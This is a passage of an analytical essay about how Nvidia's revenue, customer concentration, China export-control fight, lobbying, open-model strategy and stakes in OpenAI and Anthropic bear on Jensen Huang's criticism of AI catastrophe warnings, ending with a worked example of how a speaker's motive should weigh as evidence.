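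## How the claim fits Nvidia's commercial interests

Nvidia supplies most of the companies that those laws regulate, and it earns more whenever one of them builds more AI. If warnings scare people away from investing in AI, as Huang said, they might also reduce Nvidia's sales.

Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that Huang had resigned as chief executive and as a director, and that Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, would lead the company for the time being. An Associated Press report, republished as *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026), links the resignation to media accounts of his private life that the agency could not independently confirm. Huang was still responsible for Nvidia's sales when he made his claim in January, and neither his resignation nor those accounts affect whether the claim was right.

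### Revenue and customers

In the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, and its net income was $65.3 billion. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of the revenue, or 93%, and everything else, including the graphics cards Nvidia started with, accounted for 7%.

Slightly more than half of the revenue, $60.1 billion, came from hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia acknowledges in *Segment Information*, part of its annual report, that a limited number of customers provide much of its revenue. One direct customer accounted for 16% of sales in the quarter to July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales*. That customer may assemble servers for other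 companies, so the figure does not show how much any one cloud company spends.

If the hyperscalers cut their purchases by a fifth, Nvidia would lose about $12 billion of revenue a quarter. It keeps 74.8% of its revenue after paying for the goods, so if its other costs stayed the same, its operating income would fall by about $9 billion, from $77.5 billion to $68.5 billion. Each percentage point of hyperscaler spending is therefore worth about $450 million a quarter in profit, so warnings about AI could matter to Nvidia even if they reduced that spending only slightly.

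A pause in training large models would more likely slow Nvidia's growth than reverse it, but slower growth would still mean much less revenue. If Nvidia's revenue had grown by 50% over the past year instead of 103%, it would have been about $30 billion lower in the latest quarter.

These sums assume that nobody else would buy the chips. While demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell them to another customer. But a long slowdown could leave it paying for parts it does not need, although it can cancel or reschedule some orders. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in the spring to $279 billion in July and $390 billion by the autumn. That last amount would cover the cost of everything Nvidia sells for more than three years at the latest quarter's rate.

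Nvidia has given its investors a warning similar to Huang's complaint. In its annual report for fiscal 2025, Nvidia wrote that social and ethical concerns about AI could affect the technology's adoption and therefore Nvidia's business. It also wrote that growing attention to AI's risks and strategic importance had already led governments to restrict Nvidia's products, and might lead to more restrictions. Companies list almost anything that could go wrong in these reports, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the first statement is poor evidence that fear has reduced adoption. The second describes restrictions that governments had already imposed, mainly because of concerns about China.

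### The quarrel over China

The United States began limiting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply. In April 2025, the government required a licence for the H20 as well, and Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it no longer needed, according to Game Industry Library (2025). Nvidia also could not ship $2.5 billion of H20 chips that quarter, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter.

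That July, after Huang had met President Trump, Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted. The government then asked for 15% of the revenue. By then, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, and by late October Nvidia had sold only about $50 million worth under the new licences.

In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has more than six times the computing performance of the H20, by the measure used in American export rules. In January 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule that replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The rule limits the volume sent to China to half of what the seller has sold in the United States, and requires independent testing of the chips before export. Huang recorded the No Priors interview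 after Trump's decision, which Nvidia had wanted, and before the rule that put it into effect. In the interview, he criticised other people for lobbying governments.

The victory has not yet been worth much. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 assumes no revenue from selling data-centre processors to China. The company's position in Washington has also weakened. MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation* reports that Democrats, who will control both houses of Congress from January, are already investigating Nvidia's Chinese sales and the administration's licences for them. The Star's *Jensen Huang’s departure may signal tighter US controls on AI chip exports* (2026) suggests that Huang's resignation could lead to stricter policy while Congress debates a defence bill.

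So far, the controls have cost Nvidia a lot of money without crippling it. The H20 charge was about 2% of its fiscal 2026 revenue of $215.9 billion, and the company has doubled its revenue in a year with hardly any Chinese data-centre sales. The larger cost is the business it might have won. Huang estimated in May 2025 that the Chinese market for AI chips would soon be worth about $50 billion a year. Nvidia would lose about the same amount in a year if hyperscalers cut their purchases by a fifth, and it could hardly expect to win the whole Chinese market.

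Nvidia worked hard to loosen export controls on AI chips. It publicly opposed the Biden administration's plan for worldwide limits, which Trump withdrew in May 2025. It also fought the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip makers offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. Nvidia's declared spending on federal lobbying rose from $640,000 in 2024 to several million dollars in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each declared around $3 million. Huang's personal efforts may have been worth more than any of these sums. He told No Priors that China had taken up much of his year and that he spent a lot of time on export controls, trying to make American strategy more "nuanced".

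His case against the controls does not depend on denying that AI is dangerous. The Transcript Desk's *Jensen Huang*, a transcript of his conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, summarises his case as a worry that the United States will give up developers, technical standards and long-term influence. If Chinese programmers cannot buy Nvidia's chips, they will write software for Chinese ones, and other countries may later adopt the Chinese system. This is a serious argument, and acting on it would also mean selling more of Nvidia's chips.

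Amodei sees much greater harm in selling chips to China. He wrote in January 2025 that AI better than humans at almost everything would probably need millions of chips, and that export controls were the most important way to stop China from getting them. A year later, at Davos, he compared the sale of H200s to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic had also said that smugglers hid processors in a false pregnancy bump and packed them beside live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these stories as "tall tales".

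### Why fear of catastrophe leads to chip controls

Amodei's argument shows why Nvidia has a particular reason to dislike doom messaging. Someone who thinks that a very capable AI could kill millions of people will want to control who can build one. Researchers can copy an algorithm in seconds and store a trained model on a few disks, but large numbers of advanced chips are much harder to obtain or conceal. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that computing power is unusually suitable for regulation because governments can detect and measure it, deny it to people, and monitor a supply chain with very few companies, including Nvidia.

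The risk argument for export controls also depends on gaining time. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei proposes denying chips to autocracies to slow them down for a few years. Democracies could then use some of their lead to build AI more carefully without being overtaken. He fears that without the controls, any company that stopped to fix a safety problem would lose ground to China. The same reasoning can justify building location trackers or remote kill switches into chips. Nvidia rejected kill switches and back doors in August 2025, saying that hackers and hostile governments could exploit them.

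If the chance of catastrophe is 0%, most of this reasoning fails, and so does much of the case for limiting chips inside the United States. The case for limiting exports would survive, because many supporters of export controls worry about Chinese weapons, surveillance and cyberattacks, and have never mentioned extinction. Someone could also fear catastrophe and still oppose the controls, perhaps because they make China less willing to cooperate on safety. Discrediting the doomers would therefore help Nvidia less in its dispute over exports to China than in any dispute over a pause.

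### Why Nvidia wants many builders

Nvidia also benefits when many organisations build AI, because the largest can afford to design their own chips. Patel pointed out to Huang that Google and Anthropic mostly used other processors, including Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and that Claude and Gemini were arguably two of the world's three best models. Huang replied that Nvidia's chips suit a much wider range of work, from drug discovery to new kinds of AI model, and that anybody can operate them. Both could be right, since a hospital or a small manufacturer is unlikely to design a processor and so has fewer alternatives to Nvidia than Google does.

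Nvidia's sales have already been moving in this direction, as figures from Nvidia's *Q227 Revenue by Market Platform Slides* and the latest results show.

| Quarter ending | Hyperscalers | Other data-centre customers | Hyperscalers' share of all revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $35.1 billion | $16.1 billion | 62% |
| January 2026 | $42.2 billion | $20.1 billion | 62% |
| April 2026 | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion | 53% |
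| July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 51% |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 52% |

Nvidia's sales to other data-centre customers nearly tripled in a year, while its sales to hyperscalers rose by 71%. This growth exaggerates how widely Nvidia's business has spread, because the other customers include specialised cloud companies that rent much of their capacity to the same large AI developers.

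Open-weight models help create Nvidia's smaller customers. A company that can download a capable model needs computers to adapt and run it, but avoids the large expense of training one first. Nvidia can therefore profit from free models by selling the chips that run them. It gives away a family of such models, called Nemotron. By July 2026 it had committed $29 billion to renting cloud computers, partly to develop Nemotron and its other open models and partly for self-driving software (Nvidia). It has since agreed to buy Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models.

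On No Priors, Huang also defended open source on broader grounds, saying that universities could not teach or do research without it. He did not object to the leading labs keeping their models closed, which he called a business decision. He described a paper from China's DeepSeek as probably the greatest contribution to American AI in 2025, since American labs and start-ups could all learn from it. These benefits are real, whatever Nvidia earns from them. But nobody can take back open weights once they are released, so people who fear misuse have a reason to oppose releasing the most capable ones. Nvidia has a commercial reason to play down that fear.

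As part of the same argument, Huang said talk of rising costs is "scaring everybody out of the market." He said better chips, algorithms and model designs together cut the cost of AI more than tenfold a year, so a company six months or a year behind can stay close.

If he is right about the rate, a rival could match a leading model that cost $1 billion to train for about $316 million after six months and $100 million after a year. But Gil had raised the objection that the leaders will simply train models ten times larger. In that case the best model still costs $1 billion every year, and the rival has only caught up with last year's. Costs are falling for followers and staying high for leaders, and each side in this dispute cites the trend that suits it. Frontier labs gain if investors think the race is too expensive for newcomers, while Nvidia gains if newcomers think they can afford it,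 because they will need chips to compete.

### Interests that point the other way

Nvidia has invested in the doomers, which complicates the simple explanation that it attacks them because fear is bad for business. In September 2025 it announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and it eventually put $30 billion into the company's February 2026 funding round. In November 2025, seven weeks before the podcast came out, it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Nvidia also said that month that OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and that Anthropic would use Nvidia hardware for the first time.

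Nvidia's stakes in private companies rose from $3.8 billion in July 2025 to $47.9 billion a year later, according to its accounts. By then it had also promised another $25 billion to AI developers, companies that finance data centres, and other private firms. In the first half of fiscal 2027, gains on all its shareholdings came to $23.7 billion before tax, equal to about a fifth of its reported net income for the period.

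When Huang attacked the people running OpenAI and Anthropic, he was criticising companies whose success would make Nvidia richer. If doom messaging works as advertising for their models, as some critics believe, Nvidia profits from it as both a shareholder and a supplier. On a November 2025 earnings call, Nvidia described spending by AI developers as a "growth pillar" (FactSet, *Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). It named Anthropic, OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence among those developers, all three of which were founded partly because of fears about badly built AI.

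Still, the investments are small compared with Nvidia's sales. A $10 billion stake in Anthropic equals about eight days of Nvidia's current revenue. If Nvidia had to choose, it would protect worldwide demand for chips over that stake.

Safety work needs chips as well. If Huang's prediction that millions of AIs will watch over each AI came true, it would benefit Nvidia greatly, because every monitor needs computing power. If three monitors check all of an agent's actions and each uses a tenth as much computing power as the agent, the total rises by 30%. Testing models and defending networks against AI hackers add more, and Nvidia now sells controls for AI agents too. The company loses money when fear leads people to build less, but it may gain if they build more cautiously instead. In January, Huang mostly talked as if warnings could only lead people to build less.

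### What a motive can show

Huang would have had a commercial reason to complain about doom messaging whether or not it did damage, so his complaint is weak evidence that it did, though the claim may still be true. For illustration, if a chief executive of Nvidia would complain with a probability of 90% if the messaging did damage and 80% if it did not, a listener who started out 50% confident that it did damage should move only to 53% on hearing the complaint. If the speaker instead had nothing at stake, and would complain with a probability of 50% if there was damage and 10% if there was none, the same listener should move to 83%.

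These points affect only how much weight to give the fact that Huang said it. His arguments about radiologists or the cost of training are no weaker because he owns Nvidia shares, since anyone can check them without trusting him. Leaving his job has not removed his financial interest, at least while he keeps the shares.

Nvidia has largely followed Huang's rule that companies should not seek regulation of *other* companies, because it has mostly lobbied against restrictions on its own products. But his reason for the rule, that CEOs who seek such regulation are "advocating for themselves", applies equally to a company that lobbies against its own regulation. When Huang told officials that selling chips to China was good for America, they had the same reason to be suspicious of him that he had given for being suspicious of Amodei.

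Anthropic does worse by the rule, and export controls are a better example than any of the AI safety laws it has supported. Those laws bind Anthropic along with its competitors, whereas export controls bind Nvidia and stand to benefit Anthropic, because they hold back its Chinese rivals and may leave more chips for American buyers. Microsoft, which buys enormous numbers of chips, backed the GAIN AI Act. In March 2025, OpenAI suggested that the United States and its allies ban some Chinese models, which compete with its own. Huang could have made a stronger case in January by citing these examples than by talking about start-ups.

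But the same caution applies to Amodei's warnings about China. They are worth checking because they would benefit Anthropic even if they were mistaken, though that benefit does not show that they are mistaken.

Statements that go against the speaker's interests are better evidence of what the speaker believes. Amodei made his comparison with North Korea two months after Nvidia had promised Anthropic up to $10 billion. Someone thinking only of his company's funding might have kept quiet. Anthropic also stopped serving Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, at a cost one of its executives estimated in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Neither example is conclusive, because Anthropic had other suppliers and investors, and a reputation for principle can be worth money.

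In September 2026, Huang told Ezra Klein that labs should shut down if they cannot contain their experiments. This is the best candidate for a statement of his that goes against Nvidia's commercial interests, since a lab that shuts down stops buying chips. But five days after the interview came out, Nvidia launched its platform for containing AI agents.
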